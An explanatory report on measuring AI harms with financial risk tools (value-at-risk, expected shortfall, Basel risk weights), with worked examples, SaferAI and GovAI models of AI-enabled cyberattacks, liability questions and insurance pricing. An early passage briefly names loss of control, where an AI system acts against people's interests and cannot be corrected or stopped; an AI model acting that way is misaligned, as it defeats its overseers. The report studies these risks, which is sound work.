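# Can AI harms be expressed as monetary loss distributions for risk measurement?

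## What do value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk weights measure, and why do they need money?

Financial risk measurement summarises, in one or a few numbers, how much a firm could lose over a given period. Banks do it partly because regulators require it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of bank supervisors from around the world, agrees on common standards, which national regulators then write into their own rules. Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk weights are the main tools in these rules. All three start from losses stated in money and end in an amount of money that a bank must have available.

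Whether value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk weights could measure the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on whether AI's harms can be expressed as monetary losses. Criminals or states can use AI systems to break into computer networks, steal from them or shut them down. A person or group could use AI to help build a weapon, such as a pathogen, that kills very many people. AI can also cause epistemic damage, which is harm to people's ability to form true beliefs and to trust shared sources of information. People could also become unable to correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, which researchers call loss of control. A cyberattack causes repair bills and lost sales, so a monetary figure is at least easy to imagine, but somebody has to assign a monetary value to a death or a false belief.

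### Loss distributions and bank capital

A bank's capital is the owners' share of its funding, equal to the value of its assets minus what it owes. When borrowers fail to repay, the assets lose value, but depositors and other creditors lose nothing until the owners' stake is gone. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) also gives a public reason for requiring capital. Deposit insurance and central-bank lending support banks, and capital makes the owners pay for losses before the public does.

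The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) points out that some borrowers default every year. A bank can forecast the average cost of these defaults and cover it through interest and provisions, so it holds capital for the years when losses are higher than average. Danielsson's *Risk Regulations* (2025) describes capital as "reserves against unexpected losses". A bank could in principle hold enough capital to survive the loss of every loan it has made, but the Committee considered that wasteful. Supervisors instead choose a small probability of insolvency that they are willing to accept and calculate how much capital a bank needs to stay within it.

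That calculation starts from a loss distribution, the full list of possible losses over a period, each with its probability. Write L for the loss, which nobody knows in advance. The expected loss is the probability-weighted average of the list. Value-at-risk (VaR) at a confidence level α, such as 99%, is the loss that L will not exceed with probability α. Where several amounts qualify, the convention is to take the smallest:

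VaR(α) = the smallest amount l for which P(L ≤ l) ≥ α

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. Duellmann, Aramonte and colleagues (2011), in *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book*, a review for the Basel Committee, define it as the average of all the VaRs from level α upwards:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

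### One example, in dollars and then in deaths

Suppose that over the coming year a firm will lose nothing with probability 95%, $10 million with probability 4% and $1 billion with probability 1%. The expected loss is 0.04 × $10 million + 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10.4 million. The probability of losing $10 million or less is exactly 99%, so the 99% VaR is $10 million. The worst 1% of cases consists entirely of the $1 billion loss, and the 99% ES is therefore $1 billion. (A common shortcut, the average of all losses at or above the VaR, would give $208 million. It agrees with the formula above when the distribution is continuous, but this one has jumps.)

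The 99% VaR would still be $10 million if the worst case were $1 trillion, because VaR marks where the tail begins and doesn't measure the losses beyond that point. It is also sensitive to the choice of level. The Committee's note describes setting capital for loans as VaR minus expected loss. If a supervisor applied that method to this firm, the capital requirement would be negative at the 99% level and $989.6 million at the 99.9% level.

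Now replace the $1 billion by "seventy deaths", leave the probabilities alone, and assume that seventy deaths is the worst outcome on the list.

| Measure | Worst case is $1 billion | Worst case is seventy deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10.4 million | No single figure ($400,000 and 0.7 deaths) |
| 99% VaR | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99.9% VaR | $1 billion | Seventy deaths, no money figure |
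| 99% ES | $1 billion | Seventy deaths, no money figure |
| 97.5% ES | $406 million | No single figure ($6 million and 28 deaths) |

The 99% VaR can still be computed because a quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes, but it leaves out the deaths. The 99.9% VaR and the 99% ES still describe the distribution correctly, but both are now seventy deaths, which no firm can hold as capital. The expected loss and the 97.5% ES cannot be computed, because each averages outcomes in different units. Computing them requires an exchange rate between harms, meaning the amount of one harm that counts as equal to a unit of another. The original $1 billion corresponds to about $14.3 million per death. At half that rate, the 99% ES would be $500 million. The mathematics of the measures does not determine which rate to use.

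### Subadditivity, and why Basel changed its measure

Banks also have to combine risks across loans, trading desks and subsidiaries. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure R should have if the results are to make sense, and called measures with all four coherent. The best known is subadditivity, the requirement that the risk of a whole should not exceed the sum of the risks of its parts:

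R(L₁ + L₂) ≤ R(L₁) + R(L₂)

It is useful for a risk measure to be subadditive, meaning that the measured risk of a whole never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. Otherwise, a bank could lower its capital requirement by splitting itself into subsidiaries. Subadditivity also lets a head office set a limit for each trading desk and know that the total risk stays within the sum of the limits.

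The VaR of a combined portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose two independent business lines each lose $100 million with probability 0.8% and otherwise lose nothing. The 99% VaR of each line is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. But the chance that at least one line has a loss is about 1.6%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is $100 million, while the separate VaRs add up to zero. The 99% ES is $80 million for each line and about $101 million for the pair, well below the sum of $160 million. ES is always subadditive, meaning that the ES of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the ES of its parts.

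Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, concluded from theory and simulations that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone is no reason to prefer a more complicated measure. Duellmann and colleagues found that market losses generally do not meet the conditions that guarantee subadditivity, such as following a joint normal distribution, in part because of fat tails (extreme losses that become rarer only slowly). This dispute concerns portfolios of traded assets. The textbook case in which VaR is not subadditive is a rare, large, all-or-nothing loss, and some of the AI harms that people worry about most roughly fit that description.

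Another of the four properties is that adding a guaranteed loss of amount a to the portfolio should raise the measure by exactly a, so that R(L + a) = R(L) + a. This makes sense only if R(L) and a are in the same unit. Subadditivity similarly requires that the losses L₁ and L₂ can be added together. A measure of this kind works as a capital requirement because its output is an amount that someone can set aside against the loss.

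The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) found that VaR could not capture tail risk and that the existing VaR rules had given banks an incentive to take on such risk. Danielsson describes how the Swiss bank UBS lost $19 billion on securities made from US subprime mortgages after its VaR figures had given neither managers nor supervisors cause for concern. To capture tail risk, the Committee proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% ES for market risk, the risk of loss from changes in market prices. It expected the two measures to capture a broadly similar level of risk. For normally distributed losses they are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, but for the firm in the example above, VaR is $10 million and ES is $406 million.

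The Basel Committee adopted the change in January 2016 (Basel Committee, 2016) and kept it in *The market risk framework* (2019). However, ES is harder to test than VaR. To test a VaR model against experience, a bank can count the days on which losses exceeded the VaR, but a test of ES must also deal with the size of those losses, including outliers. Implementation has been slow. US regulators have put other parts of Basel III, the Committee's response to the 2008 crisis, into their rules, but the remaining reforms, known as the "Basel III endgame", were still only a proposal in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal had no deadline.

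### From a risk weight to a capital requirement

A risk weight is a percentage by which a bank multiplies an exposure, such as a loan, before it computes the capital required against it:

required capital = minimum capital ratio × risk weight × exposure

With a minimum ratio of 6% and a risk weight of 20%, a $100 exposure requires $1.20 of capital. US rules set several minimum ratios, depending on how well each type of capital absorbs losses: 4.5% for common equity, 6% for a somewhat broader category and 8% for total capital. The weights below come from the Congressional Research Service, and the last column applies the 8% ratio.

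| Risk weight | Example of exposure | Total capital per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | US Treasury bonds | $0 |
| 20% | Claims on US banks | $1.60 |
| 50% | Most first-lien home mortgages | $4.00 |
| 100% | Most corporate exposures | $8.00 |
| 150% | Unsecured loans more than 90 days overdue | $12.00 |

Here the regulator supplies the weight. Under Basel II, the Committee's 2004 framework, banks with supervisory approval could instead derive it from their own estimates. Three inputs matter most: the probability of default (PD), the exposure at default (EAD) and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the exposure that the bank fails to recover. Expected loss is the product of the three. For a home mortgage, the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is

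K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

where N is the standard normal distribution function, G is its inverse, and R is a correlation that the Committee set at 0.15 for mortgages. The expression in N[…] turns an average default probability into the probability for a very bad year, of a kind that should occur once in a thousand years. Take a $100,000 mortgage with a PD of 1% and an LGD of 20%. In the very bad year the default probability rises to about 11%, and the loss to about $2,200. Subtracting the expected loss of $200 leaves roughly $2,000 of capital. To express this as a risk weight, the bank multiplies K by 12.5, the reciprocal of the 8% minimum ratio, and arrives at about 25%. The weight is thus a VaR at the 99.9% level in another form. The Basel Committee chose so high a level partly to allow for errors in the banks' own estimates.

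Under the Basel Committee's Basel II text, a bank also multiplies its capital requirements for market risk and for operational risk (such as failures of processes, people or systems) by 12.5 and adds the results to its risk-weighted loans. The total combines the risks of falling bond prices, fraud and mortgage defaults, which is possible only because each is expressed in money.

Risk weights can be wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, banks held highly rated mortgage securities partly because these earned more than other assets with the same risk weight. The securities then suffered unexpectedly large losses. As a backstop, US rules also require capital of at least 4% of a bank's unweighted assets.

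### Counting events and sizing them

A mortgage has a face value, which limits what the lender can lose on it. Frauds, lawsuits and computer break-ins have none. For losses of this sort, insurers and banks often use a frequency-severity model, which separates how often events occur from how large each one is. If N is the number of events in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes, the year's total loss is

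S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

When the sizes share one average and do not depend on the number of events, the expected total is the average number of events times the average size. Analysts usually estimate the rest of the distribution by simulation. They draw a number of events at random, draw a size for each, add up the sizes, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then sort the simulated totals to find the VaR and the ES.

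The separation is useful because very different risks can have the same expected loss. A hundred incidents a year at $100,000 each and a single $1 billion incident every hundred years both average $10 million a year, but the first is a running cost while the second could bankrupt the firm.

### What a monetary loss distribution requires

To build such a distribution for an AI harm, an analyst needs three things. The first is a rate for converting each unpriced harm into money. A lender gets this from the loan agreement, which states how much the borrower owes. For deaths, epistemic damage and loss of control, the analyst has to find a rate or choose one.

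The analyst also needs probabilities, and preferably a way to check them. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct one-day 99% VaR on two or three days. Under the Basel II rules that Danielsson summarises, a bank with more than four such days had to compute its capital by multiplying its VaR by a larger factor, rising from 3 to 4. The analyst has no comparable record for a harm that has never occurred.

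The remaining requirement is to decide whose losses count. A bank's loss distribution covers only the bank's own losses, even though damage to the wider economy is a reason for having capital rules. For an AI developer, this choice could matter more than any other. If criminals use its system to shut down a hospital, the developer might lose very little while the hospital and its patients lose a great deal. The same event, with the same probability, could therefore appear in the distribution as a tiny loss or a catastrophic one, depending on whose losses are counted.

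## How are monetary loss distributions built for AI-enabled cyberattacks?

AI-enabled cyberattacks are the AI harm easiest to express as a monetary loss distribution. Most of the damage, such as repairs, lost sales and ransoms, is already measured in money, so analysts rarely have to convert it. They still have to estimate how often attacks succeed, how much each one costs, and how much AI changes those figures.

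In December 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published one of the first systematic attempts to build monetary loss distributions for AI-enabled cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a general six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Both papers cover victims' losses, not those of AI developers.

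### SaferAI's six steps

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They grade attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The categories in the methodology paper gave 560 possible combinations. The researchers kept those that were common in past incidents and seemed realistic, and where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This left nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states.

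In the second step they break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate:

expected yearly loss = attackers × yearly attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

This is a frequency-severity model with the frequency divided into three parts. The researchers further divide the probability of success into the stages of an attack. An attack fails if any stage fails, so they estimate the probability that each stage succeeds, assuming the previous one did, and multiply the results. This breakdown makes each question easier to answer and shows where AI helps attackers most. However, it also requires experts to picture particular routes to a target, and they may overlook others.

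The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is what each quantity would be if attackers had no useful AI. The researchers base these estimates on past incidents, police reports and security companies' figures, and an expert reviews them. To test the review, Murray and colleagues once falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

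Nobody has a long record of how attacks change as AI improves, so the fourth step uses benchmark results as a substitute. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. The cyber study uses Cybench, which contains 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark to represent five levels of AI capability.

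The fifth step turns these levels into numbers by expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from experts. Each expert assumes that a certain task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, then estimates how likely criminals with full access to that system would be to get through a given stage of the attack. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again.

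Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so they assessed only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

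In the last step, a computer simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Using one expert per run keeps the estimates of a consistently pessimistic or optimistic expert together.

### One model: ransomware against small firms

The scenario that the human experts assessed concerns ransomware, which is malicious software that makes a victim's data unusable until the victim pays. The attackers are groups of about ten professional criminals, and the targets are firms with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The baseline without AI is

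10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This amounts to about 128 successful attacks. The researchers calculated the 6.4% by multiplying the success probabilities of nine stages, each between 50% and 90%. They treated two further stages as certain to succeed. The damage consists of about $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is an average payment of $550,000 multiplied by the 30% of victims who pay.

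The next table gives the simulated experts' estimates of how AI changes some of these figures. "AI of October 2025" means the best results on the two benchmarks at that time. The last column shows the estimates if an AI system could solve even the hardest tasks the researchers selected. Each cell gives the best estimate or most likely value, followed by the 5th to 95th percentile range where available.

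| Quantity | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Yearly attempts per group | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Expected yearly loss | $102m | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

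The $102 million and $103 million figures are not directly comparable because the baseline figure multiplies best estimates, while the simulated figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whose average is higher. When the researchers compared averages instead, AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, all except ransomware against large firms and espionage by leading states. The researchers attributed these two exceptions partly to the simulated experts' estimates, in which AI tools hindered skilled attackers and the ranges were often narrower than in the baseline.

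In the ransomware model, simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in the total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the same gap exists in the eight scenarios that no group of human experts assessed, the results for those scenarios are too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and regard them as more useful for comparing risks.

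### Uncertainty about an average

The experts gave ranges for averages, such as the average damage per attack, and the simulation combines these ranges to show how uncertain the experts are about the expected yearly loss. It leaves out random variation in losses from year to year, so the $1.75 billion in the table is not a 95% VaR.

As a rough calculation, suppose that the four baseline figures are exactly right, that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that every success costs $0.8 million. The number of successes in a year then averages 128, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the 95% VaR is about $117 million. Most of the gap between that and $1.75 billion comes from uncertainty about the inputs.

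The output of Murray and colleagues' method supports statements about expected damages, although they present it as a way to estimate the probability that yearly cyber damages exceed a given sum. To obtain a VaR, an analyst would also have to simulate many possible years for each draw of the inputs, with a random number of attacks and a random cost for each attack. The methodology paper lists this as a possible extension. It also says the approach is likely to underestimate total risk where losses have a fat tail, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

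The loss distribution also depends on whether attacks are assumed to succeed independently. If many firms use the same software, one flaw can expose all of them at once, which makes a year with several times the usual losses far more likely.

### GovAI's estimates of cybercrime and computer worms

The ransomware model covers ten criminal groups, so its $102 million is a tiny part of the total cost of cybercrime. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates that total. Published figures range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, and commercial interests may have inflated some of those from security companies. After reviewing 27 existing estimates, GovAI therefore built its own from a UK government survey of businesses and a US academic survey of individuals, both scaled up to the world, and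 from global spending on cybersecurity.

The result is about $500 billion a year: $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, a level of harm that some AI companies say calls for extra safeguards. However, the companies' safety frameworks are typically meant for single events, while this increase could consist of a very large number of small crimes.

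*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), also published by GovAI, studies a single event that could cause losses that large. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another without the attacker breaking into each one. The paper estimates that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms released in 2017, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worse versions of them could have caused around $100 billion.

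They think most attackers don't release such a worm today because it is difficult to develop "elite exploits", tools that can take control of widely used software without any action by the user. They asked how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards, and compared this scenario with a baseline in which AI improved no further.

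Their risk model divides attackers into five classes. For each class i, the probability of an attack in a given year is the probability that the class is capable of one multiplied by the probability that at least one member is willing:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this probability by the damage gives the expected loss. The model includes only the first major attack, because that attack would change the odds of later ones. It might frighten firms into improving their security or inspire imitators.

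The report supplies its own damage figures. For the other inputs, it combines its own estimates with a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey invited 33 people, some of them cybersecurity experts and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In a second round that winter, 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts replied. Participants first read a 16-page version of the report that left out its own probabilities. They also estimated the total risk directly, in case the risk model itself was wrong.

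If AI had the assumed ability, respondents' median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was about three times the baseline. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In the risk model, which covers only the first attack, the increase was about $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Respondents broadly agreed on the order of magnitude but disagreed strongly about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are.

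The probability of a loss of $10 billion or more is a point on the loss distribution, so this survey comes closer to a VaR than the SaferAI simulation does. If that probability is above 1%, the 99% VaR is at least $10 billion. For illustration, if the probability rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, the 99% VaR would rise from below $10 billion to at least $10 billion, although such an attack would still be unlikely in any one year.

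The respondents were few and were chosen partly because they were easy to reach, so the results are at best a guide to orders of magnitude. The results are also conditional on a capability that AI may or may not have. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts came before Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with far stronger abilities of this kind, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative.

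### Benchmark tasks and cost data

The benchmark tasks used in the SaferAI approach may not match the stages of an attack. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people or negotiate a ransom. In the ransomware model, the researchers tied ransom size to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but they conceded that neither benchmark is likely to have much to do with ransom size.

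Their reply is that the experts make the connection. They ask experts to infer what else an AI system could do if it could solve a given task, and to base their estimates on that broader ability. Controlled trials that compare attacks with and without AI would be better evidence. But such trials are expensive, nobody can run a realistic one with state attackers, and they cover only AI systems that already exist. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts' estimates of AI's effect differed by less than four percentage points when they switched between Cybench and BountyBench. This is a test of consistency, and the authors acknowledge that methods which agree can all be wrong. The accuracy of the final figure therefore rests mainly on the experts' judgement, which is hard to check. (The same problem is worse for harms with no history at all.)

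The cost data are poor as well. Attackers publish little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Sources also count different things. One reported 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 a year for each person involved in ransomware. Murray and colleagues concluded that the source probably counted every email or scan. Their own estimate of 200 attempts per group is a compromise between three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400.

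Disagreements of this kind affect the result. The analytics company Chainalysis found that about 30% of ransom negotiations end in payment, while 56% of the victims in a survey by the security company Sophos had paid and recovered their data. Using the 56% figure would raise the average cost of a successful attack from $815,000 to about $958,000. Costs also change quickly. In the Sophos surveys, average recovery costs across firms of all sizes fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

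The researchers respond with wide ranges, expert review and checks against outside data. In their model, the 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis counted $813 million in actual payments in 2024, which suggests that the baseline is the right order of magnitude. This check cannot confirm the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage, or any of the changes due to AI.

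The estimates also leave out factors that would lower the losses. SaferAI assumes in its models that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not respond with new measures. Its reasons are that people still get around the safeguards of leading models and that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. GovAI's researchers are less sure that defenders will lag behind, and consider it possible that AI will reduce cybercrime overall.

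### AI's share of a loss

A bank can record the whole amount it loses to fraud, whatever the cause, but measuring the risk from AI requires separating out the part of the loss that AI added. This is currently close to impossible with total figures. GovAI concluded that cybercrime data are too incomplete for anyone to directly detect gradual increases due to AI. Even a $100 billion increase would fit within GovAI's confidence interval, which is $900 billion wide.

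Murray and colleagues add that AI systems and criminals' habits change at the same time, so a rise in attacks after the release of a new model is weak evidence that the model caused it. They propose registering predictions in advance and comparing them with the results of controlled trials. They also expect security companies to notice some of the larger effects, such as a jump in the number of attacks per criminal group. GovAI suggests more indirect methods, including looking for AI-written code in malware and tracking what criminals say about AI on their forums. These methods could show that AI is having an effect, but converting that effect into dollars would require further assumptions.

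A single well-documented theft raises the same difficulty. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record (November 2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's own investigation, reported by Futurism (November 2026), the hackers spent months preparing, which included conducting sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the only new element was the hijacked tool, which was Binance's own, and argued that the other steps needed no AI.

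How much of the $6.3 billion should count as a loss from AI? One approach compares the probability of the theft with the tool in place, p₁, with the probability without it, p₀:

AI's share = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The share of the loss attributable to the tool is 100% if the theft would have been impossible without it, and zero if the thieves would have found another way in. If the tool raised the probability of the theft from 2% to 3%, the share is a third, or $2.1 billion. The size of the theft is known, but it can't be used to estimate p₀, the probability of the theft without the tool, because nobody can observe what the same hackers would have done at Binance without it.

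Even a complete account of the theft might not show how much of the loss to attribute to AI. If the theft required both the sham interviews and the AI tool, removing either would have prevented the whole $6.3 billion loss, but attributing the full amount to each would count it twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by adding the causes one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes, which here gives $3.15 billion apiece. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the changes in their models among the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage. They can do so because they have estimates of every factor with and without AI. For a real theft, an analyst would have to assume what would have happened without AI.

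The case also falls outside the nine SaferAI scenarios, which all concern attackers who use AI. None of them treats the victim's own AI tool as the weak point.

### Losses outside the dollar figures

Even for cyberattacks, loss distributions omit some of the harm. Murray and colleagues count only economic damage, in dollars, to keep their models simple, though they note that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm and that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people. GovAI leaves out stolen intellectual property, reputational damage and effects on national security. Halstead and Righetti exclude espionage, physical damage, and harm to health and international relations, because analysing economic damage is easier and depends less on classified information.

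These omissions can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In 2015 Chinese hackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management and obtained security-clearance data on millions of Americans. The cost of repairing the computers reflects very little of what that information is worth to a foreign government. One of the SaferAI scenarios is based partly on the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after which a hacker blackmailed patients. A loss distribution in dollars would rank that breach below many ordinary ransomware attacks on larger firms.

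Two of the nine SaferAI scenarios involve sabotage of electricity companies, with power cuts that also affect hospitals. The models include the economic cost of these power cuts but add nothing for patients who die as a result. The worst power cuts are the most likely to kill people, so omitting deaths would distort ES, which averages the worst cases, more than it would distort the expected loss.

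## Whose losses should be counted, the developer's or society's?

A bank's VaR counts only the bank's own losses, but most of the loss from severe AI harms is likely to be external, falling on people other than the firm that caused them.

Whose losses to count depends on what the measurement is for. A supervisor checking whether an AI developer can stay solvent needs the developer's own losses, while a regulator protecting the public needs everyone's, including losses that victims could not recover from the developer.

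### A $500 billion harm and a $50 billion firm

Victims can recover only the kinds of loss that the law compensates. They also have to prove in court that the developer was responsible, and they cannot collect more than it owns. If they win,

developer's loss = the smaller of (its assets) and (compensable share × total harm)

If they fail to prove their case, the developer pays nothing.

The share of society's losses for which victims can claim compensation can be well below 100%. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on AI insurance, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) put the US cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's dollars, including $14 billion for deaths and $42 billion for destroyed property. Most of the total came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour, and a hotel that loses guests for this reason generally cannot sue anyone for the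 lost income.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets and no debts. Each year there is a 1% chance that criminals use its AI model to cause $500 billion of harm. Courts would award compensation for 40% of that harm, or $200 billion, if the victims proved that the developer was responsible, which they have a 25% chance of doing. The developer would then owe $200 billion but could pay only the $50 billion it has.

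| Measure | Society's losses | Developer's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss | 1% | 0.25% |
| Largest possible loss | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss | $5 billion | $125 million |
| 99.5% VaR | $500 billion | $0 |
| 99% ES | $500 billion | $12.5 billion |

Insurance regulators typically require enough capital to cover a loss expected once in 200 years (the 99.5% VaR). By that standard, this developer would need no capital.

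The gap also affects how much the developer would spend on safety. Halving the probability of the attack would save the public $2.5 billion a year on average, but the developer only $62.5 million. Halving the damage to $250 billion would save the developer nothing, because it would still owe $100 billion, twice what it owns.

Adding up every firm's and person's losses overstates society's loss, because some payments only transfer money from one party to another. A fine costs the developer money, but the government receives the same amount. It therefore belongs in the developer's loss distribution but not in society's, unless an analyst uses it as an estimate of the harm that led to it.

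### Enríquez's "AI value at risk"

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, uses fines to estimate how much a violation harms people's rights, which he considers too difficult to measure directly. Regulators have to estimate that harm when they punish a firm, so he proposes predicting fines from their past decisions. He would predict one fine for breaches of data-protection law and another for unfair treatment, then enter their average into FAIR, a standard model of information-security risk.

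In his example, criminals tamper with the data behind an AI system that selects people, so that it favours men over women. The inputs are illustrative.

| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| System's resistance | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of a fine or judgment | 60% | 80% | 100% |
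| Size of the fine or judgment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

An attempt succeeds if the attackers' capability exceeds the system's resistance. Enríquez ran 1,000 simulations and found an average yearly loss of $55,884. The 10th percentile was $30,743 and the 90th was $87,879.

A hand calculation gives almost the same average. Enríquez mentions a common formula for averaging such ranges, (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6. It gives 5.17 attempts a year, $4,167 of lost productivity and a fine of $8,333. With these inputs the attackers are nearly always stronger than the defences, so almost every attempt succeeds:

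5.17 × ($4,167 + 80% × $8,333) ≈ $56,000

Fines make up about three-fifths of the total.

Because the simulated distribution was unstable at both ends, he calculated the 95% VaR using only the simulated years between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which gave $81,589. That range contains 80% of the years, so its 95th percentile is the 86th percentile of the whole distribution (10% + 0.95 × 80%), and losses would exceed it in about one year in seven. An ordinary 95% VaR cannot be lower than the 90th percentile, $87,879.

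Cutting off the top tenth also removes the losses that VaR and ES are meant to measure. If every year above the 90th percentile had cost $1 billion, the truncated VaR would still be $81,589. More simulation runs would have made the estimate steadier without discarding any losses.

Fines are a useful stand-in for harm because regulators examine the facts of a case before they set an amount, and data protection fines have left a record that analysts can study. Fines are also a cost to the firm, so they belong in its own loss distribution however well they reflect the harm. Less data existed on unfair treatment by AI systems, though Enríquez expected fines under the EU's AI Act to provide some in the near future.

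Fines are an incomplete measure of harm to people because they leave out violations that regulators don't discover or choose not to punish. The fine in the example also doesn't depend on the number of women affected. The average fine per attack, including attacks that lead to no fine, is $6,667, which is $667 per person if the system wrongly rejects ten women and 67 cents if it rejects ten thousand. A more careful model could make the fine rise with the number of victims, but only up to the legal maximum. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that maximum is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it depends on the size of the firm.

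### How insurers price AI agents

Insurers also have to put a price on harm from AI, and much of their current work concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments account for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once. Few claims records exist, so insurers would estimate severity partly by attacking a system to see how badly it can fail, and probability by testing how often it fails in ordinary work. Exposure is how much the customer uses AI. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for AI agents, so he has a stake in this approach.

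In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price single tasks instead. To check that their dollar amounts were plausible, they collected 31 publicly documented losses ("anchors") ranging from $812 to $2.3 billion.

| Anchor | Loss |
|---|---|
| Air Canada chatbot misstates a fare policy (2024) | $812 |
| Lawyers submit citations invented by AI (2023) | $5,000 |
| Knight Capital's trading software malfunctions (2012) | $460 million |
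| Faulty CrowdStrike update disrupts Delta (2024) | $500 million (disputed) |
| Cyberattack on Change Healthcare (2024) | $2.3 billion (company projection) |

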